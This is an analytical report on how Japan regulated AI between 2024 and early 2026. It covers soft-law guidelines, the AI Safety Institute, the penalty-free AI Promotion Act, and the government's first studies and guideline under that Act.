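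They wanted to use soft law as far as possible and to consider legal regulation for AI put to high-risk uses or liable to lead to crime or human rights violations. They thought the government should first work out why hard law was necessary and whether it was fair, make the rules clear, and consider whether it could enforce them against developers who ignored them, including those abroad. The rules should fit with other countries' rules, or at least differ for reasons that outsiders could understand, and the government should be able to adapt them as the technology changed.

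These are reasonable tests, but the officials mostly listed arguments on each side instead of applying the tests to frontier models and reaching a conclusion. Regulation might reassure people and so encourage them to use AI, or it might add costs and deter companies from experimenting.

Their list of risks was broader than the February draft's. It included the use of AI for weapons, more sophisticated terrorism and cyberattacks, as well as accidents, discrimination and fraud. They listed loss of control under "other risks", next to unemployment, and said that some academics were warning about it.

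#### High-impact developers

The officials proposed to examine whether Japan needed a law, in addition to its guidelines, for developers of high-impact AI such as large foundation models. Their reasons for focusing on developers were security and systemic risks, the need to respond to incidents, and the difficulty of controlling a risk once many companies and people were using the model. They said that developers of low-risk AI, many of them start-ups and researchers, should stay free of regulation.

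The officials doubted that a model's size would remain a good guide to its abilities, and suggested considering both size and use. They said any law should build on the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct. As in the February draft, the statute would set the basic duties, but J-AISI or a similar expert body would now work out the details with industry. This would have given the state more influence over the standards than leaving them to companies and associations.

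The officials also wanted a law to cover foreign companies that supply AI to Japan. For developers that refused to comply, they suggested considering measures at the stage where someone provides or uses the AI. In the hypothetical case above, this could have meant rules for Japanese businesses that resell the company's chatbot or build products on it. The suggestion improved on the February draft, but the officials did not say what the measures would be, and a chatbot sold directly from a foreign website would still have been hard to regulate.

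#### High-risk providers and users

The officials relied mainly on existing sector laws to regulate companies that provide or use AI in sensitive fields. The health minister already had to approve high-risk medical devices, whether or not they used AI, and a doctor remained responsible for the final diagnosis. Self-driving systems already needed approval under vehicle safety law. Where no such law existed, officials would first gather evidence about how AI was being used.

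They cared most about whether AI helped a person decide or made the decision itself. They described employers who used AI to screen video interviews and had a person check every candidate it rejected. Because AI was only a support tool in these cases, they saw no move to change employment law. If AI took over the decision, they thought the government would have to consider new rules. The distinction is sensible in principle, but human review offers little protection if a tired recruiter approves every rejection.

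#### AI likely to be misused

The officials treated AI that people were likely to misuse as a separate problem, because people can also use cheap, easily built models for fraud or disinformation. They said that if someone had misused such AI, or probably would, the government or a related body should investigate as necessary, publish the results and warn the public. They also recorded calls for orders to improve the AI and for publishing the names of those responsible. They proposed considering a scheme at J-AISI modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities, in which a public agency investigates and publishes the steps that companies or users should take.

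This part applied regardless of a model's size. It mostly provided for responses after harm had occurred, an approach better suited to a wave of fraud than to a biological attack.

The officials also warned of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. They feared it because AI systems are so hard for outsiders to understand. They concluded that the authorities would need the expertise of private companies and should gather specialists at a body such as J-AISI. The second proposal is the stronger one, because relying on the companies could make capture worse.

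### From a law "within 2024" to a study group

Two days before the AI Strategy Council met to discuss the officials' paper, The Japan News' *Japanese government drafts basic AI regulation policies* (2024) accurately reported that the government would consider legally requiring major developers to disclose certain information. But its headline makes the proposal sound firmer than it was. The officials proposed only to consider whether to have such a legal framework, and they proposed no fines or inspections for developers.

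The council met for 40 minutes on 22 May and had other papers on AI strategy to discuss. Its minutes, AI戦略会議 (2024), list Okada and Takaichi as present. Jiji Press reported that the council decided to begin examining regulation as early as the summer, mainly for developers of generative AI with serious harmful effects. The aim was to prevent the development of AI that could lead to human rights violations, weapons production, crime or terrorism. The council had not yet decided who would do the work or when they would finish.

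This made a law in 2024 unlikely, since a bill would have had to be ready for an extraordinary Diet session in the autumn. On 19 July the council agreed, without meeting in person, to set up the AI Institutional Study Group (AI戦略会議, *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2024). The group did not consider its draft report until late December.

In early 2024, the five volunteers wanted binding duties with penalties and the LDP's project team wanted a legal minimum, but the government had committed itself only to studying the question of regulation. Dogan Kosterit's *Japan's AI Promotion Act* (2025) therefore overstates the government's starting position when it says that the government signalled a preference for strong regulation, then changed its mind as other countries came to see strict rules as a barrier to innovation. The paper is right that opinion abroad changed.

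## 2024 to 2026: the AI Guidelines for Business and the AI Safety Institute

While the government was considering a law for frontier models in 2024, it also introduced two softer measures. J-AISI opened on 14 February, and the economy and communications ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April.

### Who the guidelines are for

The ministries made the guidelines by merging three older texts: the 2017 draft for developers, a 2019 guide to using AI and METI's 2022 governance guidelines. According to 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), public comment on the draft guidelines ran from 20 January to 19 February 2024. The LDP volunteers presented their proposal for a law with penalties three days before comment on the voluntary guidelines closed.

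The current text, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), addresses three kinds of organisation:

- A developer researches or builds AI models and systems, which includes collecting data, training the model and adjusting it later.
- A provider puts AI into a product or service and offers it to others.
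- A business user uses AI in its own work.

Under the guidelines, a company that trains a language model is a developer, a software firm that uses the model to build a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a retailer that hires staff with the tool is a business user. A company can have more than one role. The guidelines also cover public bodies, but not people who use AI outside work or companies that only supply data. The ministries expect developers, providers and business users to take responsibility for the data.

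The roles can overlap. If the software firm retrained the model on the retailer's past hiring decisions, it would be doing some of a developer's work. The ministries ask providers and users who retrain a model to look after its safety too. Before the 2026 revision, some of the ministries' advisers wondered whether the three roles still matched companies' actual influence, according to the ministries' slides of 12 March 2026. The ministries kept the roles but acknowledged that the roles may shift as AI systems become more varied.

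### The principles and the checklist

The guidelines have ten common principles. Seven are for each company to apply in its own work: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three, on education, fair competition and innovation, are for companies to pursue with the rest of society.

The principles are broad, but some of the points under them are specific. For example, companies should keep logs that help to explain an accident and name a person responsible for accountability. They should not build or use AI to manipulate people's decisions or emotions. Each company decides how much to do about each point based on how severe and how likely it judges the risk to be, which the ministries call a risk-based approach. This spares a small firm with a harmless product a lot of paperwork, but a company that underestimates its risks will do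 too little.

An appendix explains how to put the principles into practice. The *Outline of AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2* (2026), by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, suggests that a company first read the guidelines, then use a checklist to see which points it already covers. The company then fills in a worksheet on how to deal with the rest, naming a person responsible and a date for the next review. Companies can adapt the worksheet and leave out items they do not need.

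The appendix also describes how ten companies and the city of Kobe manage AI. Most of the companies are large, such as Fujitsu, SoftBank and Amazon Web Services. The checklist and worksheet exist only in Japanese, even though foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used in Japan.

### What each company should test

The hiring tool shows how the guidelines divide the work of testing. The two ministries want the developer to study in advance, as far as it can, how its model may affect others once it is provided or used. The developer should set performance requirements for both expected and unexpected conditions, and check for unfair bias. It should also keep records of its work and document its methods, as far as possible in a form outsiders could use to check them, though it need not disclose everything.

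The software firm should decide whether the model is suitable for ranking applicants and stay within the uses the developer considers safe. It should also examine how the retailer's circumstances differ from those the developer had in mind. It should check regularly for bias and, if necessary, ask the developer to evaluate the model again.

The retailer should confirm that the tool works as specified and understand how accurate its rankings are before relying on them. Because the tool assesses individuals, the retailer should also tell applicants that it uses AI, have a person make a reasonable judgment, and give an explanation to any applicant who asks. The ministries warn about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, and suggest that staff think through the reasons for a result independently before approving it.

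This division of labour is sensible because each company checks what it is best placed to see, but the later checks depend on the earlier ones. For example, a software firm that reaches the model only over the internet cannot inspect the training data, so it has to trust what the developer tells it. The main text also leaves each company to decide how many errors or how much bias is acceptable, and does not require any of them to wait after a bad result.

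### The extra items for advanced AI

The guidelines deal most directly with extreme risk in their advice to developers of advanced AI. There the ministries reproduce the whole Hiroshima code of conduct, including its call for independent outside tests at several points before release.

The ministries define advanced AI as the most advanced systems, including the latest foundation models. They give no threshold, so in practice developers decide whether the definition fits them. In the official English translation, all companies involved with AI "should act in accordance with" the general Hiroshima principles, but developers of advanced AI are only "encouraged to refer to" the more detailed code. The ministries also expect these developers to take part in the OECD's reporting framework.

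Outside the code, the guidelines mostly cover more ordinary harms. The outline of the appendix lists 21 examples of risk, including made-up answers, leaks of confidential information, job losses and energy use. "Misuse" is one of them, but none mentions weapons of mass destruction or AI acting outside its developer's control.

### The revisions, from version 1.0 to version 1.2

The ministries promised to keep updating the guidelines. A METI official's slides from July 2025 describe about one or two updates a year, with no fixed schedule. The ministries revised the guidelines twice before 2026, The Japan News reported. The second revision, version 1.1, is dated 28 March 2025 in 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2025). Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026 and was still the latest in August, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026).

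The ministries collected opinions for version 1.2 in the second half of October 2025, so the revision took about five and a half months. The AI Promotion Act took about ten months from the study group's first meeting to the Diet passing it. Guidelines are faster, but perhaps by less than advocates of soft law usually suggest.

#### AI agents and physical AI

The most visible change in version 1.2 is the addition of definitions for AI agents and physical AI. An AI agent is an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". The definition is broad, because the ministries add in a footnote that a system needs only a certain degree of autonomy. A travel assistant that finds and books flights would be an agent. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, works out how to achieve a goal set by people, and acts on its plan without human intervention,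 as a delivery robot that chooses its own route would.

According to The Japan News, the ministries' February 2026 proposal was that companies build systems that require human decisions, such as a customer's consent to an expensive purchase. Neither the main text of the final version nor the outline of its appendix mentions such consent. If the clause survived, it is in the appendix's detailed guidance, where the ministries put suggested methods, so it would be advice rather than a general rule.

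The final text asks for human involvement in several places, but in general terms that apply to all AI. It says people should be able to control an AI system as necessary, depending on how serious the possible harm is. To avoid unfair results, it asks companies to consider having a person step in at the right time instead of letting the AI decide alone. The ministries also ask developers and providers to use guardrails, or technical limits on what a system does, in case an AI-linked robot gets out of control.

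None of this specifies at which steps an agent should stop and ask for approval. A company that sells a travel assistant still has to decide whether the assistant needs the customer's approval for every booking, only for expensive ones, or just once at setup. If it asks too often, customers may approve everything without looking.

#### How far companies use the guidelines

The ministries surveyed companies on how much they use the guidelines and drew on the answers for version 1.2. Other evidence suggests that many organisations find the guidelines hard to use. In December 2025 officials made the obstacles to using them one of three main topics for the revision, according to a secretariat paper dated 2 December. Experts also told the ministries that, as the text grew longer, it had to stay manageable for small businesses and local governments that were just starting to manage AI.

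According to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), the ministries have been working on a handbook and a chatbot. These should make the guidelines easier to follow, but they will not show how many companies follow them, since each company fills in the checklist for its own use.

### The AI Safety Institute

The government set up J-AISI inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency, a few months after Britain and the United States announced similar institutes. Several ministries support it, but it has no law of its own giving it powers over companies. In April 2026, the government was looking for a reliable way to fund it and considering whether the Cabinet Office should share responsibility for its work, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026).

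J-AISI is best known for its guides. One explains what to check when evaluating AI safety, such as harmful output, privacy and robustness, and reached version 1.10 in March 2025. Another explains how to plan and carry out red teaming. J-AISI has also released a software tool for safety evaluations and a comparison of the Japanese guidelines with the US government's AI risk framework, which helps companies that follow both.

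In its first two years, J-AISI worked hardest on businesses' concerns about AI, for instance by giving technical support for the guidelines, according to a member of the working group on strengthening the institute. That was reasonable when most Japanese companies were adopting AI that others had built, but finding out what a new frontier model can do is different work.

#### What it tests

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office presented the working group's interim proposals for J-AISI. The institute would write guides and benchmarks, develop its own ability to evaluate AI, collect information on incidents and work with institutes abroad. It would check whether new AI could be misused with serious effects, starting with language models, then agents and physical AI. It would also advise the government on how to prevent the development and spread of dangerous AI.

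These were plans. The Cabinet Office wrote of building a full-scale evaluation environment but reported no completed test of a frontier model. J-AISI would test new products only from companies that had signed memoranda of cooperation with it, so a developer could avoid having its model examined by not signing. This weakness became more important once models with strong cyber capabilities appeared that spring.

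The institute's stated mission also combines aims that may conflict. It is supposed to help make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in, encourage the spread of trustworthy AI products, and prevent threats to national security. A credible evaluator can serve all three aims, because customers are more willing to buy products they trust. The aims would conflict if J-AISI found a serious problem in a product that the government was keen to see adopted.

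#### Staff

The first AI Basic Plan called for J-AISI to double its staff, then roughly 30 according to The Japan News, and used the size of Britain's AI Security Institute as a benchmark. An April 2026 Cabinet Office paper quotes this passage but gives no longer-term headcount, so it does not confirm the target of 200 sometimes attributed to the government.

Members of the working group doubted that J-AISI had enough staff to do everything people wanted from it. One suggested that the Cabinet Office's AI office might have to explain AI risks to the public if J-AISI could not. Another said that companies which train specialists in trustworthy AI lose them to better-paying firms, and that the field needed a proper career path. Members also disagreed about how involved J-AISI should be in national security. One thought it should provide technical support, while another wanted J-AISI to bring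 together work for the public, businesses and the government.

### What a company can refuse

The guidelines give officials no power to punish a developer or delay a model's release beyond what they had in 2023. That would be true even if a developer's own tests suggested that its new model could help someone spread a dangerous pathogen, and it released the model on schedule against the Hiroshima code's advice. The ministries warn only that companies may lose business if the public considers their efforts inadequate.

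J-AISI could ask to test the model, but the developer could refuse. If J-AISI got access and confirmed the danger, it could tell the developer and the government, but it could not order the developer to publish the results or withhold the model.

Parts of the guidelines can become binding through contracts and government procurement. The appendix gives advice on AI contracts, and a customer could use a contract to require particular tests or disclosures. This works best for a company that commissions its own system, since a small firm that subscribes to a popular chatbot usually has to accept the seller's terms. The government can also set conditions as a buyer. It took the guidelines into account in its May 2025 rules on how ministries buy and use generative AI, which gives some support to Inoue and Kamata's view that the guidelines can influence procurement. But a developer that does not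 want the government's business can ignore those conditions.

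## The 2025 AI Promotion Act: what it says and why it has no penalties

In July 2024 the AI Strategy Council set up the AI Institutional Study Group to work out whether Japan needed an AI law and what such a law should do. The group recommended one on 4 February 2025, and the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May. The Act gives the government a planning body and a basis for investigating problems and advising companies. It does not require developers to test frontier models, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

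### The hearings

The group had 14 members, mostly lawyers, academics and people from business. Matsuo was the chair and Akiko Murakami, the head of J-AISI, was his deputy. After the first meeting in August 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave the group four principles. The group should promote innovation while dealing with risks, keep up with rapid change, fit in with other countries' rules, and make sure the government bought and used AI properly.

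The group's interim report lists the 15 witnesses it heard in August and September. They included Google, Microsoft Japan, Meta, a bank, a parcel company and the city of Kobe, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or any organisation of artists or writers.

On 10 September, two Japanese AI companies argued against regulating large models, according to the minutes in AI制度研究会 (2024). Furukawa, a lawyer at ABEJA, said that nobody could judge the risks of AI without knowing its use, so the state should regulate uses through each sector's laws. He also doubted the value of making developers disclose their red-team tests. He said that outsiders could not compare the results because there was no agreed method or dataset, and that large companies such as OpenAI held the know-how.

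Furukawa's argument works for a bank's credit scoring or a hospital's diagnostic tool, where a regulator already supervises the company using the model. It works much less well for extreme risks, because no sector regulator supervises someone who wants a chatbot's help with a nerve agent, and the developer may be the only company able to prevent the misuse.

Fujimura of Preferred Networks, which builds its own models, asked whether Japan had any facts that justified legislation. When a member asked which problems existing law failed to cover, Fujimura said he knew of none. He thought companies' fear for their reputation would drive unethical AI out of the market, and that the state should step in only where this failed. In his view, regulating strictly at first and relaxing later would not work, because a country that fell behind in AI could not catch up.

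He also objected that rules for frontier models were mainly about national security, and that it was unrealistic to expect foreign companies to give Japan information about that, even if a Japanese statute required it. The LDP volunteers had argued the opposite in February 2024, saying that foreign developers would neglect Japan because it had no legal powers over them. Fujimura is probably right about companies with no Japanese office or assets. But the large American developers have customers and subsidiaries in Japan, and a legal duty would give their lawyers a reason to answer Japanese officials that a request does not.

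In the closing comments, two members noted that the companies mostly wanted soft law, and one found the combination of sector laws and soft law convincing. But another comment was that important matters would sometimes need hard law. There was also a question about how the government could establish the facts before it regulated, which turned out to be the central difficulty of the Act.

### What the study group recommended

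The group said the state should generally legislate only where it cannot rely on voluntary action, and that officials should try existing laws first. It wanted any new rule to protect rights that really need protection, make clear what companies may still do, and be feasible for small companies to follow. It also wanted the government to consider whether researchers who build unsafe AI to study safety would need an exemption.

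The group never applied this rule to the developers of frontier models. For instance, it did not examine whether OpenAI or Google would, without a law, test a model for biological risks or tell Japan the results. It did decide that legislation was needed to set up a central body with authority over the ministries' AI policies and to give the government a basis for asking companies to cooperate, because it could not find out what they were doing without their help.

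The group wrote little about grave risks. It said that the government should consider whether to regulate AI that causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm to people's lives, public safety or national security. In fields that a ministry already regulated, it wanted the government to consider new rules only if the existing ones could not handle a new risk. It also described a future in which society relies on many connected AI systems that together behave unexpectedly.

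The group devoted one sentence of its recommendations to the danger that AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. It asked the ministries concerned to consider further measures, but did not name the ministries, specify the measures or set a deadline.

A table in the interim report lists risks from AI and the existing laws that apply to each. For example, the Penal Code covers fraud with a cloned voice, and vehicle safety and product liability laws cover faulty self-driving cars. In the final version, highly capable AI escaping human control is the only risk with "none" entered under "laws", yet the group recommended no specific measure for it.

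### The prime minister's instruction and the public's comments

The group and the council discussed the draft report together for half an hour at the prime minister's office on 26 December 2024. The minutes, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), do not name the members who spoke, so it is impossible to tell whether Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, who had drafted the 2024 proposal and now sat on the two bodies, defended any of it there.

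One member wanted strict legal regulation of fraud against consumers. Another, speaking from a business point of view, thought the government should start from existing laws and guidelines, identify the gaps in each industry and only then discuss legally binding rules. A third complained that Japanese employers were ignoring an OECD principle, which Japan had helped to write, that people harmed by an AI decision should be able to challenge it.

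Matsuo said the draft avoided excessive regulation that would hold back innovation while taking indispensable measures. Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba, then told ministers to prepare a bill quickly. He promised measures that a law without penalties could include: a headquarters made up of all cabinet ministers, a guideline based on the Hiroshima Process, investigations of malicious cases and the collection of information from AI developers.

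Public comment opened the next day, and individuals sent 4,217 of the 4,557 comments. According to the consultation summary, many individuals wrote that existing laws and guidelines were not enough and asked for regulation with penalties. They worried most about copyright, deepfakes and false information. Companies and associations instead mostly asked the government to keep investigations and certification light and to follow international rules.

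Only about 1% of the comments, 48 from individuals and seven from organisations, addressed the report's section on threats to life, systemic risk and national security. The consultation so provides little evidence of what participants thought about frontier models, though it is good evidence that they wanted tougher rules on generative AI.

The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) objected that foreign companies supplied much of Japan's generative AI, so the group should not base its argument on Japanese companies' tendency to obey the law. It also thought any new law should focus on risks that no existing law covered, such as loss of control. SoftBank warned that some foreign companies might weigh penalties against profits and operate in legal grey areas, and it wanted the same rules for everyone. The Japan Association of New Economy preferred duties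 without penalties, which is close to what the Diet later passed.

Officials responded to the calls for penalties by saying that the Penal Code and other laws already dealt with misuse. They added Japanese examples to the report, including criminal cases in which people had used generative AI to write a computer virus and to invent a woman for a romance scam. They also added some measures that the future guideline might include, such as steps to reduce harmful output and support for appropriate transparency about training data. They answered most other comments with a stock reply that they had noted the opinion.

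At the final meeting on 4 February 2025, officials said the edits left the substance unchanged, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). That is a fair description of the edits, which also updated the passage on American policy, listed more laws and mentioned that some countries require labels on AI-made content. One member said that the state's duty to protect lives and rights could outweigh innovation in the short term, but nobody opposed the report. Minoru Kiuchi, the science and technology minister, said he aimed to submit a bill during the Diet session then under way.

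### The reasons on record

The Cabinet Office's January 2025 briefing for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the fullest official account of the bill, sets out why officials thought AI needed its own law. One existing basic law covered research and innovation and another covered the use of digital information, but neither covered the whole path from basic research to everyday use or treated AI as a matter of national security. Officials said one body had to plan that whole path because AI moved along it so quickly.

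Their main worry was that Japan was falling behind. It trailed other countries in private investment, patents and the number of models it produced, and few people used AI. According to the interim report, about 9% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

The officials modelled the AI bill on a 2014 promotion law, the Act on Promotion of Healthcare Policy, and set the two texts side by side. Both have principles, duties for various groups, a national plan and a headquarters. Choosing this model largely ruled out penalties, since laws of this kind mostly set out what the state should do.

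The briefing explains the bill article by article but does not discuss penalties as an option. It comes closest in a comment on the guideline, which says officials saw no problem in following existing international norms through a non-binding guideline, because those norms did not necessarily require countries to bind their citizens. The Hiroshima Process, which Japan had led, thus became a reason not to go further.

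The interim report also argues more broadly that binding law is slow to draft and may deter Japanese companies even from lawful research. The group thought the government should first study how companies develop and use AI. These reasons concern regulation in general rather than frontier models in particular.

One commentator, Dogan Kosterit, attributes the lighter law to changing opinion abroad. President Trump's revocation of his predecessor's AI order on 20 January 2025 cannot have been the original cause, because the Cabinet Office had an outline without a chapter on penalties by November 2024 and the study group published its draft in December. Officials may have expected American policy to change after the November election, and the change may have made the decision easier to defend, but it does not appear as a reason in the briefing or the minutes.

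### What the Act provides

The draft bill in the January briefing has 28 articles, and the wording described below comes from that draft. It differs from the proposal of February 2024 in almost every respect:

| | Volunteers' draft, February 2024 | Government's draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Designated developers of frontier models | Research bodies and businesses of every size, public bodies and citizens |
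| Safety testing | A legal duty | Left to a guideline |
| Information for the state | Regular reports | A general duty to cooperate |
| Supervision | Reviews and inspections | Analysis of cases, guidance and advice |
| Penalties | Fines and criminal penalties | None |

#### Definition and principles

Article 2 defines "AI-related technology" as the technology needed to replace human cognition, inference and judgment by artificial means, and the technology for information systems that use it. Officials mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, but the definition is broad enough to include chips that speed up training and watermarks that identify AI-made images.

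The draft bill has no "high-impact" tier with stricter duties, although some trade websites say the Act has one. The Future of Privacy Forum analyzed the enacted law and found only one direct demand on businesses, which was to cooperate. The websites' mistake may come from the government's May 2024 concept paper, which proposed examining rules for developers of high-impact AI.

Article 3 sets out the Act's principles. Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI, make its AI industry more competitive, plan research and use together, and take a leading part in international cooperation. The state must also take steps such as making AI development and use transparent, because developing or using AI for improper purposes or by improper methods can contribute to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

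The briefing gives examples of what officials meant, such as a developer training a model on malware-writing techniques so that people without expertise could attack computers, or training one on a website it knew to be full of pirated work. Most of the examples involve bad intentions or carelessness. None involves a careful developer whose model turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody planned, which is one of the main worries about frontier models.

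#### Duties of developers and business users

Under Articles 6 and 7, research institutions, including universities, should endeavour to cooperate with national and local government measures, while businesses that use AI, or that develop or provide products and services with it, *must* cooperate. A company that trains a model and sells access to it counts as a business, whatever else it does.

This wording is stronger than that of the law officials used as their model, which requires healthcare businesses only to endeavour to cooperate. It also supports the Cabinet Office's summary of the Act over the Future of Privacy Forum's softer reading. Officials explained that businesses play a very important part in putting research to use in society.

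But the article does not list what a company has to hand over, set a deadline or attach any consequence to refusal. It also treats all businesses alike, so a restaurant that uses a chatbot to write its menus has the same duty as the chatbot's developer. Article 8 asks citizens to try to take an interest in AI and to cooperate too.

#### Articles 13 and 16

Article 13 requires the state to prepare a guideline in line with international norms and take other steps to ensure that people develop and use AI properly. The norms officials had in mind were the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct. Because the duty falls on the state, a developer that does not follow the guideline has not broken Article 13.

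Article 16 is the part of the Act closest to supervision. It gives the state three kinds of work to do:

1. Officials collect information on how people in Japan and abroad are developing and using AI.
2. They analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and consider what to do about them. They can also carry out other studies that help to promote AI.
3. They use the results to give guidance, advice and information to research institutions, businesses and others, or take "other necessary measures".

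The briefing gives modest examples of what the last phrase means, despite its strong wording: warnings to the public, new support policies and reviews of existing rules. Under Japanese administrative law, officials could not use a phrase like this to search an office or give orders that restrict a company's rights, because such powers need an explicit basis in a statute.

The bill's wording on cases is also narrower than the study group's recommendation. The group wanted the government to establish the facts when a serious problem had occurred or was likely to occur, while the bill refers to cases in which an infringement has occurred. Officials could probably rely on their general power to collect information to look into a dangerous model before anyone used it, but the article most clearly directs them to act after an infringement.

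#### The headquarters and the starting dates

The AI Strategy Headquarters has much more influence over the government than over companies. Under Articles 18 to 28, it coordinates the ministries and drafts the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet then adopts. It can ask ministries, local governments and public agencies for documents and explanations. It can also request help from anyone else when there is a special need, but officials expected to use this power for purposes such as hearing from outside experts.

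Most of the Act, including Articles 13 and 16, took effect on 4 June 2025. The chapters on the plan and the headquarters, which needed preparation, took effect on 1 September.

### Frontier models and foreign companies

The Act does not single out frontier models, so it needs no threshold to define them. Officials can ask any developer for test results without first proving that its model is large or dangerous. But they have no list of developers to watch, and no developer has to tell them that it is training a new model, so they may learn of one only when the press reports it.

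The study group wanted the law to apply to foreign companies as well as Japanese ones. It argued that people in Japan could easily reach foreign services online and that exempting their suppliers would put domestic companies at a disadvantage. It recommended considering an explicit rule on foreign businesses, but the January draft has none. The draft's wording is general enough to include foreign companies, but it does not require them to appoint a representative in Japan. The group suggested approaching a foreign company through its Japanese branch, which is possible only if the company has one.

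### For and against a law without penalties

There were good reasons to start with a light law in early 2025. Other laws already covered most of the harms people complained about, such as fraud and fake pornography. Those laws were hard to enforce against anonymous culprits, but fining AI companies under a hastily written statute would not have solved that. Developers and officials also disagreed about how to test models and which ones to regulate, so the Diet could easily have chosen a bad threshold. The light law also passed quickly, less than four months after the final report, and gave the government a body that could prepare stricter rules later.

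The argument about innovation is weaker. Officials blamed low use of AI partly on public anxiety. In an international survey quoted in the interim report, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. When another survey asked 620 people who were unsure about generative AI or unwilling to use it what would change their minds, about 22% chose a proper system of monitoring and auditing. Survey answers do not always predict what people do, but these suggest that enforceable rules might have encouraged some people to use AI.

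A more serious weakness is that the plan to gather evidence first depends on the companies under study. To judge whether voluntary action is enough or whether it should regulate, the government needs companies to report dangerous test results and near misses, but those with the worst results have the most reason to withhold them. A small penalty for refusing to answer questions would have reduced this problem without telling anyone how to build AI. The group had heard that reporting costs could overwhelm start-ups, but it could have limited the duty to a few large developers, as the volunteers proposed.

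This weakness matters more for extreme risks. When an ordinary fault appears, such as bias in a recruitment tool, officials can study the first complaints, give advice and change the rules if the advice fails, but they cannot sensibly wait for the first AI-assisted pandemic before acting. The study group accepted that some risks were grave enough to deserve special consideration, but its method of observing problems and then responding was better suited to less serious ones.

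### The review clause

Supplementary Article 2 of the January draft required the government to examine how the Act was working in light of international trends and other social and economic changes, and to take any measures it found necessary. The clause does not mention risks, but officials told the Bureau it meant considering new legislation if risks that were not yet apparent emerged or looked likely to emerge.

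The AI Promotion Act's review clause, which officials copied from a 2003 food safety law, sets no date. This allowed the government to reconsider the Act within months or leave it alone for a decade. The data protection law, by contrast, comes up for review every three years.

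## September 2025 to early 2026: the Act in use, from Sora 2 to Grok

The AI Strategy Headquarters started work on 1 September 2025, and by the end of the year the government had a national AI plan, a guideline and two studies of how people use AI. The government had also asked OpenAI to stop Sora 2, its video generator, from imitating Japanese cartoon characters. In January 2026 it asked the social network X to stop its chatbot Grok from sexualising photographs of real people. Both products were later changed, but Japan was one of many parties pressing for this.

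### The first studies under Article 16

Article 16 lets the state gather information, analyse cases and advise companies. Officials began two studies under it before the headquarters was in place, and the government released the findings with an outline of its AI plan, according to Bird & Bird's *Japan's AI Governance* (2025).

In the first study, on sexual deepfakes, officials checked about 50 web apps reputed to make them, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. Only a few still could. The others had broken the terms of service of the cloud companies hosting them, which had suspended the apps or told their operators to disable the function. Downloadable software was a bigger problem. Officials counted at least 10,000 programs for making images or video and confirmed that some could produce sexual deepfakes. Online instructions made these easy enough for secondary-school pupils to use,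 and a program keeps working once someone has downloaded it.

The cloud companies had thus done something that the Act gave officials no power to do. Officials also had trouble measuring the harm. They counted news reports and asked a charity that helps victims, which said the targets were shifting from celebrities to ordinary people. But most of the images circulate in closed online groups, and officials acknowledged that they probably could not determine the full extent of the harm.

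For the second study, officials interviewed several employers and several leading developers about AI in hiring and staff appraisal, and found no major problems. Use was still limited. In one survey, 22% of job-hunters in their early twenties had been through an AI interview, and the OECD put the use of AI in staff appraisal at 11% in Japan, against 90% in the United States. The officials noted that developers of newer interview products might pay less attention to fairness. This limits the study, since established developers with good results to report are the most likely to agree to an interview.

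The summary does not name any company or announce guidance to one. Officials said they would keep watching and consider measures with the relevant ministries. They also planned to examine how AI developers make their products safer, which could have brought the inquiries closer to frontier models.

### The first AI Basic Plan

On 23 December 2025, the cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, which is mainly about catching up with other countries. The plan warns that Japan trails even some countries with smaller economies in AI development and that the gap is widening every year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). The Japan News reports that members of the expert panel had asked for numerical targets for AI use and investment, but the government thought it was too early to set them. On 19 December, Prime Minister Takaichi had already told Kimi Onoda,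 the minister for AI strategy, to expand the plan by the following summer, with investment targets and reforms of the rules.

The plan assigns work to ministries and puts no duties on companies. A Cabinet Office paper of April 2026 quotes its passages on governance. The Cabinet Office was to carry out more Article 16 studies, with deepfakes as the named example. J-AISI was to evaluate AI models so that the government could understand the risks and take "necessary measures". Ministries were also to consider who should be liable when AI causes damage and to promote payments to owners of creative content.

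The public had less than a week to comment on the outlines of the plan and the guideline. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association said this made it doubt that the government respected public opinion. It thought the plan leaned too far towards promoting AI and should describe the risks properly. It also wanted new legislation, because AI companies had kept expanding services that use news articles despite its repeated requests that they ask permission first.

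### What the guideline asks of developers

On 19 December, the headquarters adopted the guideline that Article 13 requires. The guideline is nine pages long and covers everyone from developers to ordinary citizens. Its ten principles are almost the same as those in the AI Guidelines for Business. In a footnote, the headquarters makes clear that the businesses covered include foreign ones.

Companies that develop or provide AI should:

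- set up a system, with senior managers involved, to find and reduce risks from design through to use;
- explain within reason where their training data comes from, and tell users about the AI's limits and forbidden uses;
- assess the risk that people will misuse the AI for cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes, and take suitable measures;
- use the latest techniques to suppress harmful output, including sexually altered images, and to prevent unintended behaviour;
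- prepare plans for keeping services running or restoring them quickly after a failure;
- keep talking to the owners of the data they use.
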